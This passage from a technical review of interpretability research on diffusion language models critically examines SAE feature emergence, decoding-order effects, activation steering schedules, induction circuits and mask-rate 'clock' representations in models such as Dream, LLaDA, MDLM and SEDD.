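In Dream, by contrast, no attribute emerged in the first six blocks at any of the four layers studied, and all emergence occurred in the last two blocks. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because Dream started from an autoregressive model and inherited a tendency to finalise tokens late.

Dream probably did not inherit this pattern from its parent, Qwen2.5, which has no denoising steps. Qwen2.5 might finalise its predictions in late layers, but layers are different from denoising steps, and this wouldn't keep features at every layer from growing for three quarters of a run.

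The sampler offers a simpler explanation. HKUNLP (2024), the University of Hong Kong research group behind Dream, published code that calculates how many tokens to fill at each step. When the mask rate should fall from $t$ to $s$, the code multiplies the number of masked positions by $1-s/t$. If the sampler decodes confident positions first, the code then rounds the result down to a whole number. With 64 positions and 256 steps, this gives:

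| Steps completed | Masked positions | $1-s/t$ | Product | Tokens filled at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1/256 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 128 | 64 | 1/128 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 191 | 64 | 1/65 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 192 | 64 | 1/64 | 1.00 | 1 |

The sampler fills in no tokens during the first 192 steps. The network therefore receives the same input at each of these steps and computes the same vectors, so no feature can change at any layer. Each of the eight blocks has 32 steps, so these 192 steps are the six blocks in which Zhou and colleagues found no emergence.

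This explanation assumes that the experiment used the standard sampler. The reported settings suggest it did, since they list Dream's decoding rule as "entropy", an option in HKUNLP's code. Dream was also the only one of the four models with more steps than positions. Rerunning it with 64 steps would test the explanation and take little compute. If the sampler caused the delay, features should start to change almost immediately in the new run. The result would also matter for steering schedules based on these profiles.

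Other evidence suggests that the sampler affects when features appear. When Wang and colleagues ran Dream with one token per step, features at masked positions changed early in generation if the sampler decoded confident positions first. They tracked the strongest features of any kind, so the two results are not directly comparable, but Dream's features can clearly change before the last quarter of a run.

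### Comparing the features of MDLM and SEDD

MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and were both trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but with different losses, so comparing them is a good way to test how the training loss affects features. Zhou and colleagues took the 50 features in each model that best separated an attribute and matched each MDLM feature with the SEDD feature whose direction was closest. The average cosine similarity of the matched pairs was only about 0.08, where 0 means unrelated directions.

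The similarity was higher between two models trained to restore masked tokens. It averaged 0.23 between MDLM and Dream and 0.15 between MDLM and LLaDA, despite large differences in size. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training loss shapes the features more than the architecture does.

A figure of 0.08 is expected by chance. Vectors in MDLM and SEDD have 768 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between two random directions in that space typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The best match among 50 random directions is about 2.25 times as large on average, or 0.081. Choosing the best of 50 matches is therefore enough to explain why the result exceeds 0.036, though Zhou and colleagues suggest that the excess comes from the shared training data.

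Even so, chance-level similarity doesn't show that the two models learned different concepts. Nothing in training makes networks that start from different random weights store a concept in the same direction. One model might represent sport as (1, 0) and business as (0, 1), while another does the reverse. The cosine similarity between their sports features would be zero, although both models had learned the same distinction. Two copies of MDLM trained with the same loss from different random weights might also score about 0.08, so the result can't be attributed to the loss without that comparison.

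The higher figures for Dream and LLaDA come from a different method. Their vectors are longer than MDLM's, so Zhou and colleagues compared which tokens the features made more likely. Tokens have the same meaning in both models, so this avoids the problem of arbitrary directions. The method also has a different chance level, so 0.23 and 0.08 can't be compared directly. MDLM and SEDD share a vocabulary, so the same method would work for them and give a fair comparison.

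Some measures don't depend on the directions a model happens to use. One is the sum of Cohen's $d$ over the features that are more active for the target attribute. At layer 7, SEDD's total was 2.1 times MDLM's for sentiment and 3.4 times for formality, but only 0.8 times for topic. Another estimates how many features share the signal:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j d_j\right)^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

The value is 4 when four features are equally strong, and 1 when only one of the four has any effect. By this measure, SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many features as MDLM and formality over 2.2 times as many. These differences are better evidence that the loss matters, although they come from one trained copy of each model and could partly reflect differences between the SAEs.

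A dictionary trained on MDLM would probably fail on SEDD unless researchers first learned a map between the two models' vectors. Findings about behaviour may carry over more easily. For example, topic features emerged early in both models, with 71 and 75 percent of the growth in the first block. Sentiment features were less consistent between the models, with concentration scores of 1.44 in MDLM and 3.18 in SEDD.

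### How decoding order affects features

The order in which the sampler fills positions determines what the network sees at each step, so it could also change how features develop. Wang and colleagues tested this on Dream with 800 maths problems from GSM8K, using 128 steps and one token per step. They compared three decoding orders:

| Decoding order | Which position comes first | Correct answers |
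|---|---|---|
| Random | any masked position | 8% |
| Margin | the largest gap between the two most probable tokens | 56% |
| Entropy | the most concentrated probability distribution | 59% |

Margin and entropy both measure confidence. With 800 questions, the difference between their results could easily be chance, but the gap between either one and random order is very large.

To track the features, Wang and colleagues listed the strongest ones at each position and compared the lists from consecutive steps. Their measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If $A_k$ is the set of strongest features at step $k$, then

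$$S_k = \frac{|A_k \cap A_{k-1}|}{|A_k \cup A_{k-1}|}$$

While a position is still masked, $S_k$ is its pre-mask stability. Once the position is visible, the researchers average the amount of change over the remaining steps and call the result post-decode drift. For a position that first appears as a token at step $v$ of a run with $K$ steps, the drift is

$$D = \frac{1}{K-v}\sum_{k=v+1}^{K}(1-S_k)$$

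In the following invented example, the run has six steps and each list has three features. The sampler fills the position with "12" at the end of step 3, so the network first receives the token as input at step 4.

| Step | Position | Strongest features | Similarity to previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | masked | number, money, verb | – |
| 2 | masked | number, money, total | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 3 | masked | number, money, total | 3/3 = 1 |
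| 4 | visible | number, twelve, even | not counted |
| 5 | visible | number, twelve, even | 3/3 = 1 |
| 6 | visible | number, twelve, dozen | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The average pre-mask stability is 0.75, and the drift is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Both measures exclude the change from step 3 to step 4, when the input at this position switches from a mask to a token. Excluding it is sensible because the switch would change the features under any decoding order.

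When Dream decoded positions in random order, its features changed only slightly from step to step. With both confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at the beginning and then settled quickly, often before the position was decoded. After decoding, features in deep layers drifted more than under random order. Wang and colleagues interpret this larger drift as a stronger effect of bidirectional attention.

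Most of the change was among the weaker features on each list. The strongest feature at a position usually stayed the same under all three orders, both before and after decoding, as "number" did in the example. The Jaccard measure does not account for feature strength, so when one feature replaces another with almost equal activation at the bottom of the list, the score can fall as much as it would for a major change.

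The sampler may also make random order look more stable than it is. In the HKUNLP code, the random option fills each masked position with an independent probability. With 128 positions and 128 steps, this fills one token per step on average, but about 37 percent of steps fill none and about 26 percent fill two or more. When a step fills nothing, the next step has the same input, so the features at the two steps have a similarity of exactly 1. Wang and colleagues probably used this option, since they call their random order "origin", which is the option's name. Steps that fill nothing could explain part of the difference in stability, but not why the confidence-based orders produce large changes early on and smaller ones later. Leaving out steps with unchanged input would show how much of the difference remains.

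The orders also leave different positions masked. Halfway through a run, random order leaves a mix of easy and difficult positions, while the confidence-based orders leave mostly difficult ones. An average over masked positions can therefore differ between orders even if no individual position behaves differently.

Wang and colleagues found that features changed more under the two accurate decoding orders than under the inaccurate one, random order. They only conjecture that feature dynamics are a useful signal of performance, and three decoding orders are too few to establish a general correlation. The experiment also doesn't show that feature change improves accuracy, because random order often makes the model choose a token before it has enough context, which could both cause wrong answers and alter how the features develop.

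A better test would compare correct and incorrect answers within a single decoding order. The entropy order produced roughly 470 correct and 330 incorrect answers, which should be enough for the comparison. If the correct answers also had more early change and more drift in deep layers, the link would not depend on differences between samplers. To test for causation, researchers could hold the features at masked positions fixed for several steps, without changing the decoding order, and measure whether accuracy falls.

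## Steering with features as a causal test

A feature can track a property of the text without influencing what the model writes. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah tested for this influence by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations during generation. They steered with the top-ranked positive-sentiment feature at each of three layers. For MDLM, a classifier's average confidence that its text was positive rose from 25.5 to 41.5 percent. For SEDD, it stayed at 29.0 percent, although SEDD's feature at the deepest of the three layers separated positive from negative reviews more clearly than MDLM's did.

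The best layers for reading an attribute are not always the best ones to steer. In MDLM, a simple classifier read sentiment slightly better from layers 8 to 11 than from layers 5 to 7. Yet switching from a negative to a positive push changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points at layers 5 to 7, and by 60 points at layers 9 to 11. Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier pushes have more layers left to amplify them. SEDD doesn't fit this explanation, because its later layers were better for both reading and steering. The same switch changed its share of positive texts by 91 points at layers 8 to 10 and by 39 points at layers 5 to 7. Zhou and colleagues still used layers 5 to 7 in their main SEDD experiments, to match MDLM, so those results probably understate how well SEDD can be steered.

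### Where and when to push

The basic formula is the same for all transformers:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one layer and position, $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ in the SAE's decoder, $m_f$ is a scale for that feature, and $\alpha$ is the strength the researcher chooses. In an autoregressive model with a cache, each position gets one push. In a diffusion model, the researcher can push at every denoising step, and so has to choose the steps as well as the positions. Wang and colleagues write this as

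$$X_k' = X_k + \alpha\, m_f\, s_k\, v_f^{\top}$$

where $X_k$ has one row for each position at step $k$, and $s_k$ is a column of ones and zeros that selects the rows to push. They consider pushing either every position or only the masked ones.

In "The □ □ barking all night", the second option changes only the vectors at the two blanks. The first also changes the vectors at "The", "barking", "all" and "night". Those tokens are already fixed, but pushing their vectors can still affect the blanks through attention. Zhou and colleagues, who push every position, show that a push can directly affect only tokens that are still masked. They assume that the indirect effect through attention matters less, but they do not measure it.

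Repeated pushes don't build up in the residual stream, since each denoising step starts again from the embeddings of the current text. A push at step 5 can affect step 6 only through the tokens that the sampler kept.

Researchers also have to decide which token positions to extract the direction from. In autoregressive models they often use the last token of the prompt, but with bidirectional attention a useful direction may come from another position. Zhou and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging over all positions in their example texts.

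### Steering scores for Dream and LLaDA

Wang and colleagues compared steering in Dream and LLaDA with steering in the autoregressive Qwen and LLaMA. They started from neutral openings such as "Once upon a time," and generated 30 tokens, using 30 denoising steps in the diffusion models. For each feature, they measured two changes, averaged over five openings. The concept gain $C$ is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept. The fluency term $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text:

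$$P = \frac{p_{\mathrm{before}} - p_{\mathrm{after}}}{p_{\mathrm{before}}}, \qquad S = C + 0.3\,P$$

If steering doubles the perplexity, $P$ is −1 and the overall score $S$ falls by 0.3, which cancels a concept gain of 0.3. The table shows the results for SAEs with 80 active features. Dream has two sets of results because Wang and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on masked and visible positions.

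| Layer | Qwen, $C$ | Qwen, $S$ | Dream (masked), $C$ | Dream (masked), $S$ | Dream (visible), $C$ | Dream (visible), $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

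Dream has the higher score at every layer except 14. The gap is widest at layer 27, where Dream scores up to 0.38 and Qwen −0.02, but steering hardly works in Qwen at that layer. At their best layers, Dream scores 0.38 and Qwen 0.15. Only about 0.05 of that 0.23 difference comes from the concept gain, and the rest from the fluency term.

The meaning of the fluency term therefore matters. At layer 27, steering with the visible-position dictionary lowered the perplexity of Dream's text by 18 percent. The text may have become more fluent, or just more repetitive, since repetitive text also has low perplexity. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, which made its perplexity deceptively low, so they judged LLaDA by fluency ratings instead.

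The combined score is also lopsided, because a fall in perplexity can add at most 0.3 while a rise can subtract any amount. At layer 1, LLaDA scored 0.13 overall, while LLaMA scored −2.29 despite a concept gain of 0.08, which implies that LLaMA's perplexity rose to about nine times its original value. The gap was smaller at layer 26, where LLaDA's better dictionary scored 0.20 and LLaMA scored 0.04.

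Other differences in the setup make it hard to attribute the results to the type of model. Wang and colleagues steered every position in Dream but only masked positions in LLaDA, so the results don't show which model is easier to steer. They report using the same range of steering strengths for all models, but their appendix lists a strength of 2 for Qwen and 3 for most of the Dream runs.

Dream's vectors also received a push at each of 30 steps, while Qwen's received only one. More pushes don't necessarily have a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues steered Dream with a feature for words such as "upper" and "limit", the text kept repeating such words with 10 steps but mentioned a limit only briefly with 50. A likely reason is that a 10-step run has to fill about three positions at once, and the push favours the same words at each of them. There is only one example per setting, so a proper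 test would vary the number of steps across many features.

A fairer comparison would adjust the steering strength for each model until both expressed the concept equally, then compare their fluency. It would also include steering with random vectors of the same norm, to show how much of the effect depends on the feature.

### The argument for an adaptive schedule

Pushing at every step may be wasteful if an attribute takes shape during only part of the run. Zhou and colleagues therefore vary the strength over time. For each attribute, they push 20 features together at each SAE layer:

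$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha\, w_t \sum_{j} \delta_j\, v_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average activation between two kinds of text, such as sports and business news. The weight $w_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and uniform steering sets it to 1 throughout. The adaptive schedule divides the run into blocks and sets each block's weight to its share of feature emergence, divided by the largest share. If three blocks have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.17.

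Their argument for this schedule treats steering as a budget problem and rests on four premises:

1. Steered and unsteered generation start from the same row of masks, and each step depends only on the current text. The total KL divergence between the two processes is therefore the sum of the divergences that arise at each step.
2. For a small push of strength $\alpha_t$, the gain in the attribute is proportional to the strength, $s_t\alpha_t$.
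3. The divergence from a small push grows with the square of its strength, $\tfrac{1}{2}c_t\alpha_t^2$. It has no linear term because it is zero without a push and can't be negative.
4. Gains add up across steps. No step has a negative sensitivity $s_t$, and every step has a positive cost $c_t$.

The best schedule then sets $\alpha_t$ in proportion to $s_t/c_t$, so it pushes hardest where a push achieves the most for its cost. Let $\rho$ be the total gain under this schedule divided by the gain under a uniform schedule with the same total cost. Zhou and colleagues prove that

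$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t}\;\sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2/c_t}}{\sum_t s_t}$$

In a run with two steps, where $s = (3, 1)$ and both costs are 1, uniform pushes of strength 1 give a gain of 4 at a total cost of 1. The best schedule uses strengths of about 1.34 and 0.45 and gives a gain of 4.47 at the same total cost. This matches the formula, which gives $\rho = \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{10}/4 \approx 1.12$, an improvement of 12 percent. Swapping the two strengths reduces the gain to 2.68, so getting the timing wrong is worse here than ignoring it.

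Now suppose the costs are 3 and 1. The first step is still three times as sensitive, but its cost is also three times as high. The ratio $s_t/c_t$ is therefore 1 at both steps, $\rho$ is 1, and uniform steering is optimal. This could happen in a diffusion model, because the first few tokens affect both the topic and everything else in the text.

Zhou and colleagues can't observe either quantity directly. They use the growth of a feature's activation as a stand-in for sensitivity and assume that costs change slowly, conditions they describe as "plausible but not formally verified". The mathematics also assumes small pushes, while the experiments use strengths up to 20. KL divergence is only a rough measure of damage, because it also counts the changes to the text that steering is meant to produce.

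### Results on seven tasks

Zhou and colleagues steered four models towards positive sentiment, sports, and a change of style, separately and in every combination, for a total of seven tasks. The style target was again formality for the two small models and informality for the two large ones. For each task and method, they tried strengths from 1 to 20, with 200 texts each. Among the strengths that kept perplexity and fluency within set limits, they chose the one with the highest classifier confidence.

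The table shows averages over the three single-attribute tasks. Each cell gives the classifier's confidence in percent, then a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5. "Mean difference" is a simple alternative that doesn't use an SAE. It pushes the model's activations along the difference between their averages for the two kinds of text.

| Model | Unsteered | SAE, uniform | SAE, adaptive | Mean difference | Instruction in the prompt |
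|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 2.32 | 89.5 / 2.06 | 89.1 / 2.15 | 69.9 / 1.34 | – |
| SEDD | 33.4 / 2.23 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 89.1 / 2.17 | 97.1 / 2.12 | – |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 3.56 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 84.8 / 2.97 | 52.8 / 3.41 | 63.6 / 3.15 |
| Dream | 30.8 / 3.75 | 99.5 / 2.05 | 98.8 / 2.21 | 95.5 / 2.96 | 54.1 / 3.57 |

The features clearly affect the output in all four models, but the case for adaptive timing is weaker. Adaptive steering produced significantly better text than the next-best SAE schedule in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, but it often steered less strongly. For sentiment in SEDD, adaptive steering reached 76.7 percent confidence, compared with 97.2 percent for uniform steering and 93.4 percent for a schedule that steered at full strength within a limited window.

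Comparing the schedules at equal confidence removes this problem. In that comparison, adaptive steering had better quality than uniform steering at 82 percent of the points. At equal quality, however, it had higher confidence at only 47 percent. The two comparisons should favour the same method if confidence always rises as quality falls, but they can disagree if, for instance, stronger steering ruins the text without raising confidence further. The adaptive schedule may therefore help mainly by avoiding excessively strong steering.

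At equal $\alpha$, adaptive steering did as well or better in 97.5 percent of cases, but this is little evidence about timing. Adaptive weights never exceed 1, so the method always applies less steering in total. If one of eight blocks has 71 percent of the emergence, the average weight is only $1/(8 \times 0.71) \approx 0.18$.

The same problem affects the test of the theorem. Zhou and colleagues predicted that attributes with more concentrated emergence would benefit more from the adaptive schedule, and the three attributes ranked as predicted in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA. But they measured the benefit at equal $\alpha$, where a more concentrated schedule also pushes less and should do less damage whatever its timing. A better control would shuffle the adaptive weights across the blocks, which would change the timing while keeping the total push the same.

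Adaptive steering helped least in Dream, where it significantly improved results on three of seven tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Dream's autoregressive origins. Dream's standard sampler may again be responsible, since with these settings it would fill no positions in the first 192 of 256 steps. Pushes during those steps would have no effect, good or bad, so uniform steering would act only in the last quarter of the run. If only that quarter is counted, Dream's concentration scores fall from 4.1–5.0 to 1.0–1.25, where 1 means a schedule has no advantage.

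The adaptive schedule needs less tuning than uniform steering. Using one strength for all seven tasks, instead of the best one for each, lowered confidence by an average of 0.2 to 1.2 points with the adaptive schedule and 1.4 to 9.2 points with uniform steering, depending on the model.

Steering also has side effects. Pushing SEDD's 20 sentiment features at strength 5 raised classifier confidence in positive sentiment from 29.0 to 71.5 percent, but it also raised formality from 57.7 to 90.0 percent, so "sentiment" is an incomplete label for these features. High classifier confidence also doesn't guarantee meaningful text. One steered output from Dream included "a match in 3 final the all match good", which the classifiers labelled positive and about sport with 100 percent confidence.

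### Do simpler directions work as well?

In Dream and SEDD, steering with the simple mean difference was competitive with SAE steering. Dream's text was considerably more fluent with the mean difference than with the SAE, though confidence was slightly lower. In SEDD, the mean difference gave higher confidence than adaptive SAE steering, with almost the same fluency.

SAEs did much better in MDLM and LLaDA, but the range of strengths tested may explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues scaled the mean-difference vectors to length 1, while the size of an SAE push depends on the feature differences $\delta_j$, so the same $\alpha$ can produce pushes of different sizes in the two methods. In LLaDA, the best strength for the mean difference was 19 on all three single tasks, near the limit of 20, and fluency had barely fallen, so stronger pushes might have worked better. In MDLM, the simple directions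 raised perplexity sharply at every strength tested, so values below 1 would have been worth trying.

Research on autoregressive models is another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues based their steering evaluation partly on the one in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark whose title states that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a more recent comparison, CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Steering with mean differences in the residual stream scored 84.5, while steering with mean differences between SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

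In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues find that the results of steering with SAEs depend on the task, how researchers select features, and the quality of the baselines. They do not dismiss SAEs for steering, but they recommend trying direct activation directions before training an SAE. They think SAEs are easier to justify when researchers want a reusable set of features for exploring many questions. This seems reasonable for diffusion models too. If steering with a mean difference changes sentiment, researchers know that some combination of directions affects it, and they can use an SAE to test the parts separately.

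### Why a successful push doesn't reveal the mechanism

Successful steering shows that adding a direction changes the output under the conditions tested, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the same behaviour.

A feature can pass both the reading and steering tests even when steering works through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for sports texts and −1 for business texts, but no later layer uses it. The second is normally 0, and later layers make the model write about sport whenever it is positive. A feature with the direction (0.7, 0.7) would be more active on sports texts because of the first number, and steering along it would make the model write about sport by raising the second. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which patching an activation changed a model's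 answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the intervention.

Large pushes make this more likely. In *Steering Without Breaking*, a strength of 1 adds the average difference between the two kinds of text, and the best results for LLaDA mostly came at strengths of 15 to 20. Values that large may still occur naturally at single positions, because a feature that is active on only a few words has a low average, but adding them at every position is much less natural.

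Researchers also have to separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the SAE's reconstruction errors. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the decoded features to the original vector, which preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The main text of *Steering Without Breaking* gives a formula that does this, but the appendix describes replacing the whole vector with the decoded version. If the experiments followed the appendix, some of the loss in quality came from reconstruction errors, and the comparison with simpler directions was unfair to the SAE. Running the same procedure with a steering strength of zero would measure the loss from reconstruction alone.

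A stronger test of whether the model normally uses a feature would set the feature to zero in texts where it is already active, then check whether the attribute fades. Even this test can miss a feature the model uses if another pathway carries the same information. In diffusion models, the network also recomputes the feature from the visible text at the next step, so removing it at one step may have little effect even if the model relies on it. The test should therefore also remove the feature over longer stretches of the run.

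## How small diffusion models copy repeated text

It is easiest to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and how they work together, in very small models with a simple task. One such task is induction, where a model fills in a missing token in a repeated sequence by finding the other copy and predicting the matching token. Catruna and Radoi worked out how small masked diffusion models do this. They also found that the models compute the mask rate, although they are not given it directly.

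### Induction in autoregressive models

The attention part of each layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at the others.

Suppose a text contains "X B" and, much later, another "X". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers combine to predict B:

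1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends one position to the left. At B, it writes into the residual stream that the preceding token is X.
2. At the second X, a head in a later layer builds its query from the token X itself. The best match is the key at B, which now includes the information about the preceding token.
3. This later head, the induction head, attends to B and raises the logit of B as the next token.

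Without the first step, a search for X would lead to the earlier X rather than the token after it. One-layer models have no earlier head to perform that step, and they don't form induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. Random tokens make this a strict test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

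Induction heads attracted attention because they may explain much of in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it receives more text. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 autoregressive transformers and found that induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLPs, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

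### Why a mask changes the circuit

The second step depends on a visible X at the position that makes the prediction. In LLaDA and similar models, that position holds a mask. The mask's embedding is the same everywhere, so the model must first gather information from the surrounding tokens and then use it to locate the other copy.

Dream might avoid this problem. Because of its one-position shift, it predicts the mask in "X □" from the vector at X, as an autoregressive model would. Induction heads inherited from Qwen could therefore still work, as long as the token to the left of the mask is visible.

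Catruna and Radoi compared autoregressive and masked diffusion models with the same architecture, which had one to three attention layers and no MLPs. They gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly the repetition favoured the correct token. Their induction score is in nats (natural-log units). Each additional nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, so a score of 4 corresponds to a factor of about 55.

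The diffusion models scored 4.13 when the copy they had to find came before the mask and 4.07 when it came after. An autoregressive model can't do the second task because causal attention blocks access to later tokens.

The diffusion models can use context on both sides of the mask, but they did worse than the autoregressive models when only the left context was visible, scoring 2.23 compared with 3.46. When both sides were visible, the diffusion models' score rose to 4.39.

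This comparison is a fair test of the two circuits, but it may put the diffusion models at a disadvantage. Autoregressive models train only on predicting from the left, whereas diffusion models train on every combination of visible and masked tokens. The diffusion circuit also needs an extra step because it must construct its query from a neighbouring token instead of reading it directly.

The gain from the second side is surprising. In a sequence of random tokens from a large vocabulary, X will rarely occur outside the two copies, so the left neighbour alone should be enough to find the answer, and the right neighbour adds almost no new information. The right neighbour probably helps because the search is imprecise, and a second clue makes the correct position stand out more. The score with both sides is close to twice the score with the left side alone, which is what two equally strong,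 independent clues would produce. Checking this would require a score for the right side alone.

### The circuit step by step

In a text that contains "X B Y" in one place and "X □ Y" in another, two kinds of first-layer heads collect information from neighboring tokens. Previous-token heads attend one position to the left, and next-token heads attend one position to the right.

| Stage | Vector at B in "X B Y" | Vector at the mask in "X □ Y" |
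|---|---|---|
| Input | token B | mask |
| After the previous-token head | token B, X on the left | mask, X on the left |
| After the next-token head | token B, X on the left, Y on the right | mask, X on the left, Y on the right |
| After the induction heads | no change needed | B copied from the other position |

The induction heads in later layers match the clues at the mask with the same clues at B. Some heads match the left neighbour and others match the right. The heads then attend to B and copy it, which raises B's logit at the masked position. The circuit works in both directions because matching and copying do not depend on whether "X B Y" comes before or after "X □ Y".

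Catruna and Radoi first located these heads by ablation, disabling parts of the model and measuring the fall in the induction score. Another way to separate the left and right pathways is to use prompts in which the two neighbours suggest different tokens. Suppose the text contains "X B Z" and "W C Y", and the query is again "X □ Y". The left neighbour, X, now suggests B because B followed it earlier, while the right neighbour, Y, suggests C because C preceded it. If the circuit works as described, disabling the previous-token heads should shift the prediction towards C, and disabling the next-token heads should shift it towards B.

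The weights provide evidence of a different kind, because they show how the matching works and not just which heads it requires. The vector at each position is a sum of the token's embedding, its position embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. The score that decides how much the mask attends to B can therefore be split into one term for each pair of parts:

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_a \sum_b a^{\top} W_{QK}\, b$$

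Here $a$ runs over the parts of the vector at the mask, $b$ runs over the parts of the vector at B, and $W_{QK}$ is the matrix the head uses to compare them. The split is exact because Catruna and Radoi had replaced the model's varying normalisation with a constant.

If an induction head matches left neighbours, its largest term should be the one in which the previous-token head supplied both $a$ and $b$. This held for every induction head they selected, and next-token heads played the same role for heads that match right neighbours. These terms ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, while every other term was below 2.4. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so compared with a term of zero, a term of 2.7 multiplies a position's weight by about 15 and a term of 8.3 by about 4,000.

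In the diffusion models, earlier heads prepare both the query and the key. This is the main difference from the autoregressive circuit, in which an earlier head has to prepare only the key.

To study the copying step, Catruna and Radoi calculated how attending to each token would change the logits at the mask. For a representative head and 26 randomly chosen tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit. Over the whole vocabulary, about one token in five received the highest logit when the head attended to it. This is far above chance, but the head alone would usually rank some other token first, so other heads probably have to reinforce the copy.

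### A clock that nobody gave the model

The induction circuit relies on nearby tokens. Catruna and Radoi masked more and more of the text while keeping the two tokens on each side of the target visible. In the two-layer models, the induction score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as the mask rate reached 90 percent, possibly because masking removed distractions. When they masked the nearby tokens instead, the score fell to about 0.5.

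Induction doesn't depend on the overall mask rate, but the models compute it anyway. Catruna and Radoi trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from an activation vector, to estimate the mask rate from the vector at a single position. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Before the first layer, $R^2$ was about 0 because each position's vector had no information about the other tokens. After the first layer's attention, it was between 0.82 and 0.91 at both masked and visible positions in the six diffusion models they tested.

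Attention could compute the mask rate simply. Suppose a head attends equally to all positions, every mask has the value vector $v$, and the values of real tokens average to roughly zero. If 30 of 100 positions are masked, the head's output is about $0.3v$. If 80 are masked, it is about $0.8v$. The coefficient of $v$ is therefore roughly the mask rate, and the head outputs it at every position.

The mask rate falls steadily during generation, so it indicates what stage generation has reached. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal masked diffusion model doesn't need the stage as an extra input. One reason is that the number of masks in the input almost determines the stage. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the paper's formula implies that the stage, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of at most 0.016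 around the value expected from the number of masks.

So it is a little odd that the trained models compute a clock. But a small model can't make full use of the visible tokens, and the mask rate may help it roughly estimate how uncertain it should be.

To test whether the clock affects predictions, Catruna and Radoi kept the text around a masked position fixed and added masks at distant positions. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. This alone doesn't prove that the models use a clock, because masking distant words also removes information, which might make even an ideal model less certain.

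Their patching experiment avoids this problem. They ran each model on a lightly masked text and a heavily masked one, then copied only the part of the vector that represents the mask rate from the heavily masked run into the other. The visible text stayed the same, but entropy rose in all six models. The patch produced between 13 and 88 percent of the full difference between the two runs, and about 40 percent on average. A random change of the same size had little effect. Catruna and Radoi expected a partial effect because they patched only the position being predicted, and later layers could recalculate the true mask rate from the other positions.

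### The clock in LLaDA and Dream

In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence of a clock in two much larger models, Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with additional training on preferences. They trained small neural networks as probes to predict, from the vector at a single position, what fraction of the answer was already filled in. In LLaDA-1.5, $R^2$ was above 0.5 at every layer, and results for Dream were similar. Probes trained only on masked positions did slightly better than those trained only on visible ones.

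Linear probes worked well in the early and middle layers of both models but did no better than guessing the average in the last layers. The neural probes still recovered some of the information there, so the last layers seem to store it in a nonlinear form.

Rulli and colleagues then changed vectors to resemble those from a different stage of generation. They divided generation into 100 stages and calculated the average vector at each one. To shift a vector, they subtracted the average for its current stage and added the average for the target stage. Shifting vectors in late layers towards the end of generation made the predictions more confident, and shifting them towards the beginning made the predictions less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence.

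The way they calculated the averages makes these results hard to interpret, because each average combines masked and visible positions. Let $\tau$ be the fraction of positions that are visible, $m$ the average vector at masked positions and $v$ the average vector at visible ones. The average over all positions is

$$\mu_\tau = (1-\tau)\,m + \tau\,v$$

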